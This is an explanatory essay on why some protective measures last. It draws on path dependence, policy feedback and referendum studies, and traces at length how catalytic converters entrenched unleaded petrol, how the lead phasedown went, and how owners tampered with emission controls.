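# What made protective measures durable in other fields, and whether AI safeguards can be made to last the same way

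## What makes a protective measure hard to reverse

A protective measure is a device, rule or programme that people adopt to reduce a harm. Examples include catalytic converters, substitutes for refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, building codes, vaccination and AI safeguards. AI safeguards limit harmful behaviour by an AI system or harmful use of it, and may be built into the model, the software around it or the chips, or set out in rules. A measure is durable if it is still in force and effective after the political support that produced it has faded.

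Many protective measures turn out to be easy to reverse. *The Quest for Durability*, by the political scientists Jordan and Moore, reports that governments in Canada, Australia, the United States, Spain and Germany have all cut back climate policies, and that governments scaled back or dismantled some policies that had looked ambitious and popular at the start. Other measures last for decades under governments of different parties, even with almost no campaigners left to defend them. Since early popularity does not distinguish the two groups, the difference must come from how people design a measure or what happens after they adopt it.

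### The rule, the equipment and the effect

A protective measure can last as a rule, as physical equipment, or as the protection people actually get, and any of these can end while the others continue. If a state repeals its building code, houses already built under it remain as strong as they were. A rule on car exhausts can stay in force while owners remove the required device from their cars. A vaccination programme leaves no equipment behind, so its effect weakens with each group of children who miss their doses, whatever the law requires.

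Jordan and Moore similarly distinguish between the durability of a policy's means (such as a tax or an emission limit), its goals and its outcomes. They also discuss what political scientists call drift, in which a rule stays the same while circumstances change. For example, if legislators don't raise a welfare payment with inflation, it buys less every year even though they never voted to cut it.

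Because of drift, they do not treat rigidity as a virtue. A policy needs what they call durability devices, such as long-term targets, independent agencies, or regulations that push firms into investments they cannot recover. It also needs flexibility devices, such as monitoring and scheduled reviews, so that officials can correct mistakes and keep up with new technology. The two kinds of device conflict. For example, a scheduled review that lets officials tighten an outdated standard also gives opponents a set date to try to weaken it.

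### A keyboard that nobody had to defend

The order of letters on a keyboard is the best-known example of something that lasted without anyone defending it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses it to explain path dependence, the idea that events long past, even accidental ones, can shape how a process turns out.

By his account, the typebars of an early typewriter jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession, and its inventor, Christopher Latham Sholes, rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the clashes. The arms maker Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. QWERTY had only a small lead at the start of the 1880s, when there could not have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Competitors soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, some with a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words.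 But touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, was from the start a method for Remington's keyboard. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of the rival machines began offering QWERTY as an option.

David put this down to three conditions. The first was what he called technical interrelatedness. A firm gets more from a typewriter if it can hire people who know the layout, and a typist gets more from her training if firms own matching machines. (This is a case of complementarity, in which each of two things works properly, or is worth having, only if the other is present.) The second was economies of scale, because each new user made the system cheaper for the next. The third was that the investment in training was close to irreversible. Manufacturers could change a keyboard at little cost, but typists could not easily unlearn one, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the layout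 typists already knew.

An urn that starts with one red ball and one blue illustrates the mathematics. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball drawn is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second red raises it to 3/4. Early draws therefore affect the mixture more than later ones. The mixture eventually settles, but the share of red could end up almost anywhere between 0 and 1. If returns to the leading colour increase without bound, however, a theorem by the economist Brian Arthur and colleagues implies that one colour's share converges to 1 with probability one, though nobody can know in advance which colour.

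David went further, arguing that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the gain from the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) disputed this claim in *The Fable of the Keys*. They reviewed the history and the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. The Navy experiments were biased at best and fabricated at worst, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page hosted at MIT. David later replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, arguing that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than his critics had presumed.

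In one respect, the dispute matters little for protective measures. *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular statement of the critics' case in *Reason* magazine, accepts the modest claim that the past influences the future, but distinguishes it from the dramatic claim that people get stuck with choices that no longer suit them. Making a good measure last requires only a version of the modest claim, namely that early choices make it harder to switch later. Railways are an example that doesn't depend on disputed typing tests. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* describes how new lines have nearly always taken the gauge of the lines they connect to, even where engineers preferred another, and how established railway companies are reluctant to convert unless their neighbours do too.

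The critics do have a point, though, that survival is evidence of lock-in only where somebody wanted a change, and this applies to laws too. If QWERTY is about as good as Dvorak, typists never had much reason to switch, so the layout's survival shows little about how hard it was to switch. Similarly, Jordan and Moore relay the suggestion that some policies last because they are so ineffectual that nobody bothers to oppose them.

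### Starting such a process on purpose

In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) considered how policymakers might deliberately start a path-dependent process. Most writers on path dependence study past outcomes, often ones they regret. The paper is about climate change, which it calls "super wicked" because time is running out, the people trying to solve it also cause it, no central authority governs it, and governments keep pushing the burden into the future. It compares this situation to that of a smoker who pays someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, knowing she will want them back by then.

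They propose three questions for anyone designing a policy. What would make the policy hard to reverse from the start? What would deepen support for it over time? What would expand the group of people who support it?

Four processes are relevant to the answers. Lock-in, in the broad sense, is any process that makes reversal more costly or difficult. Levin and colleagues use the word only for durability that a policy has from its first day, which is more clearly called "immediate lock-in". The table uses their example, private health insurance in the United States, which grew from a 1930s decision to exempt prepaid hospital plans from tax.

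| Process | How it works | Question it helps to answer | US private health insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate lock-in | Reversal is hard from the day of adoption | Immediate stickiness | Members liked the tax-favoured plans at once, so repeal meant taking a benefit away |
| Self-reinforcing process | The cost of reversal rises over time | Deepening support | Employers, hospitals and doctors learned to run a complicated private system |
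| Increasing returns | The benefits of staying rise over time | Deepening support; widening coverage | Colleges trained staff for the system, which cut insurers' costs |
| Positive feedback | Newcomers join, and by joining strengthen the position of those already in | Deepening support; widening coverage | Workers without cover saw what others had and sought it too |

Membership of the Blue Cross plans grew from 600,000 in 1937 to around 6 million in 1940 and over 15 million in 1945. Each increase made a universal public system harder to introduce. The processes that make a measure hard to reverse will entrench a bad arrangement as readily as a good one.

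Of the items on this list, lawmakers tend to think first of immediate lock-in, which political institutions can provide. The American separation of powers makes a law hard to pass and then hard to undo. A Westminster-style government can change course much more easily, and Levin and colleagues cite Canada's 2011 withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty, as an example. They consider immediate lock-in useful because it gives a policy time, but a policy can do without it if support begins to grow fairly soon. They treat deepening support and widening coverage as prerequisites.

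They also think immediate lock-in is unlikely ever to be enough. A provision that resists repeal may protect a standard too weak to matter, and it changes little if it never covers anyone beyond the first group. They are suspicious of sweeping laws that demand new behaviour from everyone at once, because most fail to pass, and those that do pass can be so abrupt that compliance breaks down. They call a large reform that the next government reverses "faux paradigmatic" change. They put more hope in small steps that accumulate. For example, the US Endangered Species Act of 1973 contained a minor-looking duty on federal agencies to maintain species viability on federal land, and this duty transformed forestry in the Pacific Northwest only in the 1990s.

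Widening coverage also carries risks. The first beneficiaries may want to keep others out, as when a firm profits from a clean product only while its competitors do not make one. A change that wins over a new group may also take away what the original group had gained, so that new supporters only replace old ones.

### Policies that make friends and enemies

Political scientists study this growth and loss of support as policy feedback, the way a policy in force creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. The idea goes back to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of American tariffs, which Jordan and Moore take as their starting point. Industries that depended on the tariff fought to keep it, while those it hurt adapted, ran out of resources to fight it, or closed. "New policies create a new politics," Schattschneider wrote. A tariff is more secure when its opponents have also gone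 out of business than when it has only gained supporters.

Paul Pierson, whose 1993 article revived the subject, distinguished two ways a policy can affect people. It can change their resources and incentives, for instance by paying them or by leading them to make commitments that are hard to undo, such as buying a house that only makes sense with a particular road or railway. It can also change what they notice and how they interpret it. For example, Americans who receive a benefit through the tax code often credit the market instead of the government, so they defend the policy less warmly. This problem is probably worse for protective measures than for most policies, because their benefit is an accident or illness that did not happen.

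In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik followed what happened to American reforms after they were enacted, including airline deregulation, emissions trading and changes to farm subsidies. He argues that the reforms that lasted destroyed the existing policy subsystem, roughly the agencies, committees and interest groups that had run the old policy, and reorganized politics around the new policy. He did not conclude that every major reform would do this. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), written while opponents were still fighting the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reform, described the power of reforms to remake politics as "contingent, conditional, and contested".

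Another reason for caution about safety rules is that most research on policy feedback concerns pensions and other welfare programmes, which give concentrated benefits to people who know they are getting them. Regulation usually imposes concentrated costs on a few firms and spreads a small benefit over everybody else. Jordan and Moore therefore expect regulation to create opponents more readily than supporters, and so to last less well, unless its design offsets this tendency.

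Jordan and Moore also object to how scholars have gathered the evidence. They say researchers, including Levin and colleagues, have mostly picked policies already famous for lasting and traced them back to their origins. Anyone who studies only surviving policies will find feedback that supports them, but can't learn whether the supposed cause of survival was also present in policies that passed and then faded, which Jordan and Moore call "non-cases". They instead start at adoption and trace policies forwards. They follow four European Union climate instruments in this way, including a voluntary agreement on carbon dioxide from cars that ran from 1999 to 2008 and was then replaced by a binding regulation.

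### What happened after close votes

Another way around the problem is to start with proposals that reached a vote, including those that lost. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff did this in doctoral research at Stanford, tracking more than 800 US state policies that had gone to close referendums since 1900.

Freitas-Groff used a regression-discontinuity design, in which he took proposals whose vote share fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing and compared what share on each side were in force later. A proposal that wins 50.5 percent of the vote is likely to be similar in popularity and most other respects to one that wins 49.5 percent, but only the first becomes law. Passing narrowly rather than failing narrowly raised the chance that a policy was in force 20 years later by 40 percentage points, and the effect was the same after 40 and 100 years, according to *Zach Freitas-Groff*,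 Stanford IRISS's summary of the dissertation. After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers.

The figure for failed proposals matters as much as the figure for those that passed. Many failed proposals came back and passed within a few years or decades, but few of the rest passed later. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) reports that land conservation advocates also brought failed proposals back. Municipalities where a referendum barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums.

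Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence to declining public attention after a referendum. Interest in an issue is near its peak at the time of the vote, and afterwards people move on, so nobody tries to repeal what passed or revive what failed. Policies that drew more news coverage before the election, or that directly affected more people, persisted somewhat less. He did not find that policies build their own support over time, or that voters change their minds once a policy is in force.

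That is hard to reconcile with the feedback literature. Perhaps neglect protects most laws, and organised supporters matter mainly for the few that stay in dispute, but the referendum data do not establish this. If neglect is what usually protects laws, we cannot assume that a measure that stays in the news and has well-funded opponents will last as well as the average law.

The average has other limits. Freitas-Groff recorded whether a policy, or some version of it, was in place. A law that inspectors enforce every week counts the same as one they have forgotten, so the study measures how long rules last but doesn't measure equipment or effects. It also has few cases from any single field, such as pollution control. He found signs that policies persist less when lawmakers can adjust them up or down, as with taxes and much congressional legislation, because a failed proposal often passes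 later in a weaker form. Technical standards have many adjustable settings, so they look more like these policies than like a yes-or-no vote.

### Four tests

The mechanisms reduce to four tests that apply to any protective measure, such as a catalytic converter or a restriction on an AI chip.

How hard a measure is to reverse depends partly on who would gain from removing it. The tariff Schattschneider studied lasted because the people with the most at stake wanted it and their opponents had given up. A regulation usually starts in a weaker position, and the incentives of individuals matter as well as those of lobbies and legislatures. An industry may accept a device that individual owners would gladly remove, so tampering, the removal or disabling of a device after sale, needs separate treatment from repeal.

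A protective measure is harder to reverse when removing it would also spoil something people want for reasons unrelated to safety. This applies David's idea of interrelatedness. A measure is easier to reverse when nothing else depends on it, and easier still when the product runs better without it.

Long-lived equipment also slows both the spread of a protection and its loss after repeal. Suppose an appliance lasts 15 years and owners replace theirs at an even rate. A rule for new appliances then reaches about a fifteenth of the appliances in use each year, and a third of them after five years. If the rule were repealed after reaching all of them, two thirds would still have the protection five years later, provided that owners left it alone.

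The last test is whether a few people who never adopt the measure, or who abandon it, can undo its benefit for everyone else. A householder who builds below the code mostly endangers that one building. Protecting a whole community from a contagious disease depends on keeping the number of unvaccinated people low. In some cases one person is enough, as when someone strips the safeguards from a downloadable AI model and can then give copies to anyone who asks.

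## How catalytic converters entrenched unleaded petrol

A catalytic converter in a car's exhaust system turns harmful gases into less harmful ones. The exhaust flows over a surface coated with metals such as platinum, which speed up chemical reactions without being used up. The main products are carbon dioxide and water, according to EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter*. The first converters, on 1975 models, treated carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons). Around 1980 carmakers moved to "three-way" converters, which also break down nitrogen oxides.

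Refiners had added lead compounds to petrol since the 1920s as a cheap way to raise octane, a measure of how well petrol resists igniting too early in the engine. But lead ruins catalytic converters, an effect engineers call poisoning. Lead from the exhaust settles on the catalyst and stops the gases from reaching it, and it can also destroy the catalyst's platinum and rhodium (Hagner, 1999, *Historical review of European gasoline lead content regulations*).

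Small amounts of lead can poison a catalytic converter. In *Amoco Oil Company et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1974), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted evidence that petrol averaging more than 0.03 grams of lead per gallon poisons converters. At that level, a car that travelled 15 miles on a gallon would put about 100 grams of lead through its engine in 50,000 miles. American petrol contained about 2.2 grams per gallon before 1970, according to *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, so the same car would have put through more than 7 kilograms over that distance.

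A converter soon becomes useless without unleaded petrol, so cars fitted with one could use only that fuel. Most older cars could use either leaded or unleaded petrol, though some older engines relied on a little lead to protect their valve seats.

### How a limit on exhaust became a rule about fuel

In April 1970 Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, predicted that by 1974 GM and probably other carmakers would have catalytic converters that could cut the main pollutants to near zero (UPI, *GM chief thinks Detroit can eliminate pollution*, 1970). By September he was telling senators that GM did not know how to meet the limits they wanted for 1975 models.

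The Senate's bill required those cars to emit 90 percent less than 1970 models. Since 1970 models were already cleaner than older ones, Cole calculated that this meant cutting hydrocarbons by 98 percent and carbon monoxide by 97.5 percent from their 1960 levels. In his letter, which appears in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970), he wrote that GM had achieved very low emissions in experimental cars, but that the bill would make it build millions of low-emission cars and guarantee each one for 50,000 miles. He added that GM's ability to cut particulates as far as the bill required would "depend absolutely on the availability of unleaded fuel".

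Congress adopted the limits anyway in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, which required cuts of at least 90 percent in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from 1975 models, and in nitrogen oxides from 1976 models. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone each deadline by only one year. The Act left the choice of device to carmakers, but Congress foresaw that they might choose one that lead would damage, and gave the EPA power to restrict any fuel additive that would significantly impair an emission control device in general use.

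The EPA used this power in January 1973. From July 1974, every station that sold 200,000 gallons or more a year had to offer at least one grade of unleaded petrol, with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon. Carmakers had to label cars that had converters and fit them with a filler inlet that accepted only the nozzle of an unleaded pump. A retailer who put leaded petrol in such a car could be fined $10,000 a day.

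Without such a rule, the two industries might have waited for each other. Stations had little reason to set aside a pump for a fuel that no car yet needed, and carmakers could hardly sell cars that would run out of usable fuel on a long journey. Because cars travel, the fuel had to be sold across the whole country, even where few people had bought the new models.

Oil companies sued the EPA over its rules. The court found that making petrol without lead was neither difficult nor very expensive. But years of leaded petrol had left deposits in the pipes, tanks and vehicles that carried it, and the companies would have to clean or replace some of them. Amoco, one of the companies suing, already sold unleaded petrol on a large scale, and 92 percent of it met the new limit on lead. In May 1974 the court upheld nearly all of the rules.

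By then the exhaust limits were weaker. In April 1973 the EPA had postponed the 1975 limits by a year and set interim limits in their place. It expected the interim limits to require converters on every new car in California, about a tenth of the national market, and on only some cars elsewhere. According to *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*, an EPA chronology, Congress granted a longer delay in 1974 at the industry's request.

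Converters still spread beyond California. Ford's president told a Senate subcommittee in May 1973 that about 15 percent of the company's cars for the other 49 states would need them. A week later GM's president said that most of GM's cars, and perhaps all, might have them. He said converters gave GM more assurance of meeting the limits, with better performance and no loss of fuel economy. GM fitted them to nearly all its new cars within a year, according to *Auto Emission Testing and Standards*.

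The same article describes an alternative, Honda's CVCC engine, which burned fuel cleanly enough to meet the limits of the time without a converter. If other carmakers had followed Honda, the exhaust limits would not have created a market for unleaded petrol. The EPA considered rival technologies in 1973 and concluded that American carmakers would have to rely on converters for another five years. So converters and unleaded petrol were adopted together partly because of what the largest manufacturers could build in time, much as the QWERTY keyboard took the lead because of what Remington happened to be making.

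### Why going back became more expensive

Each car sold with a catalytic converter added to the demand for unleaded petrol for as long as it ran. By 1982, slightly more than half of the petrol made in the United States was unleaded. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, attribute the eventual disappearance of leaded petrol largely to cars with converters replacing older ones.

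If the government had tried to make all petrol leaded again in 1982, most cars built since 1975 would have lost the use of their converters. Carmakers could not have met the exhaust limits with the cars they were then building, and refiners would have had less use for the equipment they had bought to raise octane without lead. Such a reversal would have been more disruptive with each passing year, even though nobody had strengthened the supply rule.

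Pairing catalytic converters with unleaded petrol also gave carmakers a reason to defend a rule imposed on another industry. The same thing happened later with sulphur, which also impairs emission controls. Planetizen's *EPA's New Rules for Clean Cars and Gasoline* reported that when the EPA moved to cut the sulphur in petrol, carmakers sided with environmentalists and only the energy industry opposed the change.

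Converter cars ensured that filling stations sold unleaded petrol, but did not stop them from selling leaded petrol too. Older cars went on using leaded petrol, and because it was cheaper, some owners of converter cars also used it. Outside the United States, only Canada and Mexico sold unleaded petrol in July 1975, according to EPA's *Working Catalysts Required on Imported Cars* (1975). The agency ruled that a converter car driven in any other country had to get a new converter before entering the United States. It estimated that 35,000 to 40,000 cars a year would otherwise arrive with converters that no longer worked.

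### The separate limits on lead in leaded petrol

The EPA also restricted the lead in leaded petrol to protect people's health. This measure had a different legal basis and was harder to justify at first. When the agency proposed the health limits in February 1972, few published studies supported them. The official who drafted the limits had trouble finding scientists willing to back them in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

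In November 1973 the EPA announced final rules limiting the average lead content of all the petrol a refinery made, including unleaded (EPA, 1973). The limit was to fall in steps from 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 to 0.5 in 1979, but the EPA later postponed the last step until October 1980. In 1977 Congress gave small refineries looser limits until October 1982, with the loosest for the smallest.

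Averaging the lead content over all grades rewarded refiners for making more unleaded petrol, but as cars with converters spread, the same health limit allowed more lead in each leaded gallon. Under an average of 0.5 grams per gallon, a refinery whose petrol is half unleaded can put 1 gram in each leaded gallon. Once three quarters is unleaded, it can put in 2 grams.

### Why large refiners defended the limits

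Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 having promised to cut regulation. His vice president, George Bush, chaired a Task Force on Regulatory Relief, which the White House's *Statement by the President on Regulatory Relief* (1981) credited with eliminating many needless rules. That August the White House announced a review of the lead limits. According to Loeb's history of the episode, *Leading the Charge*, all sides expected the review to weaken the limits. Makers of lead additives argued that the limits were unnecessary because lead was disappearing from petrol anyway, and small refiners said they could not comply in time.

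In February 1982 the EPA asked for comments on relaxing the 0.5-gram limit, either for all refiners or for small ones only. It also proposed suspending the October deadline for small refiners. It received hundreds of replies. All 60 independent health professionals and all 32 state and local governments that commented opposed relaxing the limit.

They had much better evidence than the EPA had ten years earlier. A national survey by the Centers for Disease Control showed that average blood lead fell from 16 micrograms per decilitre to less than 10 between 1976 and 1980, as the lead used in petrol fell from 105,000 to 50,000 tons per half-year. Blood lead also peaked in summer, when people burned more petrol. Paint and food, the other main sources, did not vary by season, so they could not explain the peak.

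In August 1982 the EPA proposed replacing large refiners' limit on average lead across all petrol with a limit of 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. This made little difference at first, because nearly half of all petrol was still leaded, but it stopped refiners from adding more lead to each leaded gallon as unleaded petrol's share grew. The agency estimated that refiners would use 16.2 billion grams of lead in 1990 under the new limit, compared with 38.8 billion under the old one. It still proposed a looser limit of 2.50 grams for small refiners, but dropped it on October 29 and announced that all refiners would have to meet 1.10 grams, large ones from November and small ones from July 1983.

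Small refiners challenged the EPA's new limit on lead in petrol in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 1983). No large refiner challenged it, and Texaco, Gulf, Sun and Exxon filed a joint brief supporting the agency. The court struck down an interim limit for small refiners but upheld the final one. The judges thought the health evidence would have justified banning lead from petrol altogether.

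Many refiners had opposed lead regulation since the 1920s, yet they gave up the fight just as a friendly government offered to relax it. Loeb says they did so because public opinion was firmly against deregulation, and because refiners that had already paid for equipment to make high-octane unleaded petrol cared more about fair competition than about looser rules. Relaxing the limits would have given an advantage to competitors that hadn't bought the equipment.

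The court case supports the competition explanation. The EPA calculated that under the proposed concession, small refiners would take business from large ones, and the small refiners' share of all the lead in petrol would rise from 9 percent in 1982 to 34 percent in 1990. United Refining's position also fits this explanation. The company had counted as small under the old definition but not under the new one, so it could no longer benefit from a concession to small refiners, and it joined the large companies in supporting the rule.

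Newell and Rogers give much the same account. They write that the vast majority of the industry wanted the limits rescinded until several larger firms realised that their investments gave them an interest in keeping the limits and removing the exemptions. However, they cite no evidence from inside the firms.

Investment explains the split in the industry better than public opinion does, because small refiners and additive makers faced the same public and did not change sides. Perhaps Exxon and Texaco felt more public pressure because they sold petrol to motorists under their own names, but the comments that the court describes show pressure on the EPA and don't explain why any refiner changed sides.

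The EPA relied mainly on the health evidence, so the refiners' change of position does not show that they caused the tighter rule. Newell and Rogers also think that this evidence forced the administration to look for an alternative to rescission. Without it, large refiners might have obtained equal treatment through equally loose limits for everyone. Their change of position still mattered because it left the administration without a united industry in favour of relaxing the limits.

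Converters probably helped to create this division. They had raised unleaded petrol's share of the market above half, which gave refiners a reason to buy octane equipment whatever happened to the health limits. Refiners that had bought the equipment had less to lose from a strict limit on lead. Because the cost fell unevenly and some firms paid early, a rule that the whole industry had resisted gained supporters within the industry. Jordan and Moore would not usually expect regulation to gain such support.

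### Trading lead

The administration reconciled a tighter limit with its promise of regulatory relief by letting refineries trade. A refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed could sell the difference to one that used more, as long as the two together met the limit. The table shows an invented example in which the limit is 1.10 grams per leaded gallon.

| | Refinery A | Refinery B | Together |
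|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol made (gallons) | 10 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| Lead allowed (grams) | 11 million | 11 million | 22 million |
| Lead used (grams) | 8 million | 14 million | 22 million |
| Credits (grams) | sells 3 million | buys 3 million | 0 |

Suppose refinery A can remove lead for half a cent per gram, while refinery B, which has older equipment, would spend 2.5 cents. Removing 3 million grams would cost A $15,000 and B $75,000. If B pays A one cent per gram, or $30,000, to remove that lead instead, B saves $45,000 and A makes $15,000. The total amount of lead is the same as if each had met the limit alone.

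Banking applied the same idea over time, letting refiners save unused lead allowance and draw on it until the end of 1987. The limit fell to 0.50 grams per leaded gallon in July 1985 and to 0.10 in January 1986. A refinery that made 10 million gallons at 0.30 grams late in 1985 could save 2 million grams. In 1986 it could add these to the 1 million grams that the new limit allowed for the same output, and so make another 10 million gallons at 0.30.

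Newell and Rogers estimate that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with a uniform limit, though the EPA did not collect full data on prices. According to anecdotal reports, credits sold for less than one cent per gram before banking began and for two to five cents afterwards. Traded credits grew from about 7 percent of all the lead used in mid-1983 to more than half in mid-1987.

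Newell and Rogers also report that stricter limits led more refineries to install isomerization, a process that raises octane without lead. Compared with individual limits, trading shifted adoption toward refineries that could cut lead cheaply. That made the whole reduction cheaper, but the research did not test whether trading increased adoption overall, and Newell and Rogers acknowledge that a rigid limit might have led to more adoption.

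Credit trading could have made the rule less durable. The refiners who changed sides in 1982 had already bought equipment, but a refiner that bought credits could put off buying it, and so had less to lose if the rule went away. Loeb, however, thinks trading mattered more for the agreement it made possible than for the money it saved, because it gave small refiners a way to comply and let the administration present a tighter limit as a market reform.

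Trading also made cheating easier. Service stations found they could add alcohol to leaded petrol, count the result as extra leaded gallons with a low lead content, and sell the credits. About 300 of these blenders were reporting trades by the start of 1985, and twice as many a year later, so the EPA had to process a large number of reports, many full of errors. Some refiners claimed credits for petrol that did not exist, and a false credit could change hands several times before anyone noticed. The agency turned to audits, and in 1987 alone it proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

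*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), the EPA's own analysis, justified the 1985 reductions by both of the original purposes, protecting health and protecting catalytic converters. The agency expected the rule to cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and to bring benefits of about $1.9 billion, not counting effects on blood pressure. A complete ban on lead in petrol for motor vehicles followed in January 1996, when almost none was left.

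Newell and Rogers estimate that the limits on refiners accounted for about 36 percent of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Most of the rest came from the replacement of old cars. The additive makers were therefore right that lead was disappearing from petrol, but the limits made it disappear several years sooner.

### How leaded petrol left the rest of the world's roads

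West Germany took the two steps in the opposite order, limiting lead before it sought converters, which helps to separate their effects. It limited lead in petrol to 0.4 grams per litre in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976 as a precaution, although German researchers could not then prove that lead from petrol harmed children. These limits reduced the lead in petrol but did not create a general supply of unleaded. According to Hagner, that supply came only after the government decided in 1983 that it wanted converters, mainly because it blamed nitrogen oxides for damage to forests.

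The German government added tax breaks. Modifying a car to meet one low-emission category cost 450 to 750 marks and could save the owner 911 to 1,638 marks in tax. Germany also pressed its neighbours to act, because cars cross borders and its exporters feared heavy losses without a common standard. French carmakers objected that converters would raise the price of the small cars they exported. In 1985 European governments agreed that every member state must offer unleaded premium petrol from October 1989.

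The change took much longer elsewhere. In 2002, 27 years after the first converter cars, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, according to *The Fuels Campaign*, a page by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). That year governments, companies and international organisations set up the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, with UNEP as its secretariat. The partnership went on to help 86 countries phase out lead. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006, and Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021.

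The obstacles were mostly on the supply side. A speech that UNEP prepared to mark the end of leaded petrol lists resistance from companies that made the lead additive, worries about the price of unleaded fuel, leftover stocks of the additive, and the need for investment to replace the octane that lead had provided. Imported cars probably raised demand, because those built for Europe, Japan or the United States arrived with converters, which gave their new owners a reason to want unleaded petrol even in countries without exhaust limits.

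It is hard to say how much each factor contributed. UNEP ran the campaign, so it credits the campaign with a large part, though it does not count 31 of the 117 countries as supported. Still, converters on imported cars had clearly not been enough to end leaded petrol by 2002. Where most cars were old and the local refinery depended on lead, leaded petrol was also entrenched, and someone had to pay to upgrade or replace the equipment.

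### Aircraft that still use leaded fuel

Small aircraft with piston engines have no catalytic converters, and leaded fuel remained standard for them long after it had disappeared from American roads. The Federal Aviation Administration approved an unleaded alternative for all piston aircraft engines in 2022, but it did not reach most airports. In October 2023, the EPA determined that lead emissions from these aircraft endanger public health. American regulators and the industry have set the end of 2030 as the target for replacing leaded fuel.

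The absence of converters fits this history, since no new aircraft ever required unleaded fuel as 1975 cars did. But there are other explanations. Many aircraft engines need higher octane than car engines do, and because an engine failure in flight can kill, regulators have to approve a new fuel for each type of engine and airframe. The market for aircraft fuel is also tiny compared with that for car fuel, so refiners have less reason to develop a substitute. Finally, the 1996 ban does not apply to aircraft, because it covers petrol sold "for use as a motor vehicle fuel" (EPA, *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives*).

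The comparison can't separate these causes. The German case is better evidence for the effect of converters, because the fuel and the engines were otherwise much the same before and after. The aircraft do show that engines already in use can keep a harmful fuel on sale as well as a clean one. A 2024 law requires American airports that sold leaded aviation fuel to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless they offer an approved unleaded replacement sooner. In 1974 the government had required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol for much the same reason, so that owners of existing machines would not be left without fuel.

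### What electric cars and repealed climate rules change

Recent American rollbacks of climate rules do not remove the need for converters. Greenhouse-gas limits never required them, since a converter turns other pollutants partly into carbon dioxide. The EPA proposed repealing its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles in July 2025 and did so in February 2026, but it kept the limits on carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides, which petrol cars need converters to meet.

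Refiners supported the rollback for reasons unrelated to lead. When the EPA announced that it would reconsider the vehicle rules, their trade association, AFPM, welcomed the news and said the existing standards would ban most new petrol cars. Refiners want people to keep buying petrol cars, and those cars need unleaded petrol.

Electric cars need neither a converter nor petrol. As they spread, fewer people have a stake in unleaded petrol, but the market to which leaded petrol could return also shrinks. Nearly all the remaining petrol cars will have converters, which leaded fuel would damage just as it did in 1975.

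In 1974 the D.C. Circuit noted that the EPA's fuel rule rested on a finding that converters would be in general use and that no other technology would. If another technology approached general use, the agency would have to compare costs and benefits again to keep the rule, so electric cars might have weakened the legal case for it. Since 1996, however, the Clean Air Act itself has banned lead in road fuel, with no condition about converters, so Congress would have to amend the Act to bring leaded petrol back.

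## Emission controls that owners removed from their vehicles

A car with a catalytic converter would also run on leaded petrol, and its driver would notice little when the converter stopped working. Carmakers and large refiners had a stake in unleaded petrol, but an individual car owner could save money by buying leaded.

The filler inlet that the EPA required on these cars had a restrictor, an opening too narrow for the nozzle of a leaded pump. A restrictor keeps drivers from putting in leaded petrol by mistake, but it does much less to stop a driver who wants leaded petrol, because he only has to widen the opening once to use any pump for as long as he keeps the car.

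### How many drivers used the wrong fuel

EPA inspectors checked 4,426 cars and light trucks from model years 1975 to 1984 in 14 cities. They found obvious tampering with emission controls on 22 percent, and 14 percent were running on leaded petrol when they needed unleaded, according to *Smog Control Abuse Cited* (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The inspectors classed another 29 percent as "arguably tampered" because they could not tell whether anyone had done the damage on purpose. The true rate of tampering could therefore have been anywhere from 22 to 51 percent. In EPA's *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980), 18 percent of vehicles were clearly tampered with and 46.5 percent were doubtful. With so many doubtful cases, the two surveys can't show whether tampering was becoming more common.

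Misfuelling looked much rarer at petrol stations in California. Between December 1977 and July 1982, the state's Air Resources Board ran about half a dozen surveys in which observers watched drivers refuel. About 2 percent of the drivers used the wrong fuel, according to *Vehicle misfueling in California*.

Part of the gap probably arises because observers at the pump count fill-ups, while inspectors count cars. If an owner buys leaded petrol only now and then, an observer can catch him only on those days, but an inspector may notice the widened filler neck at any time.

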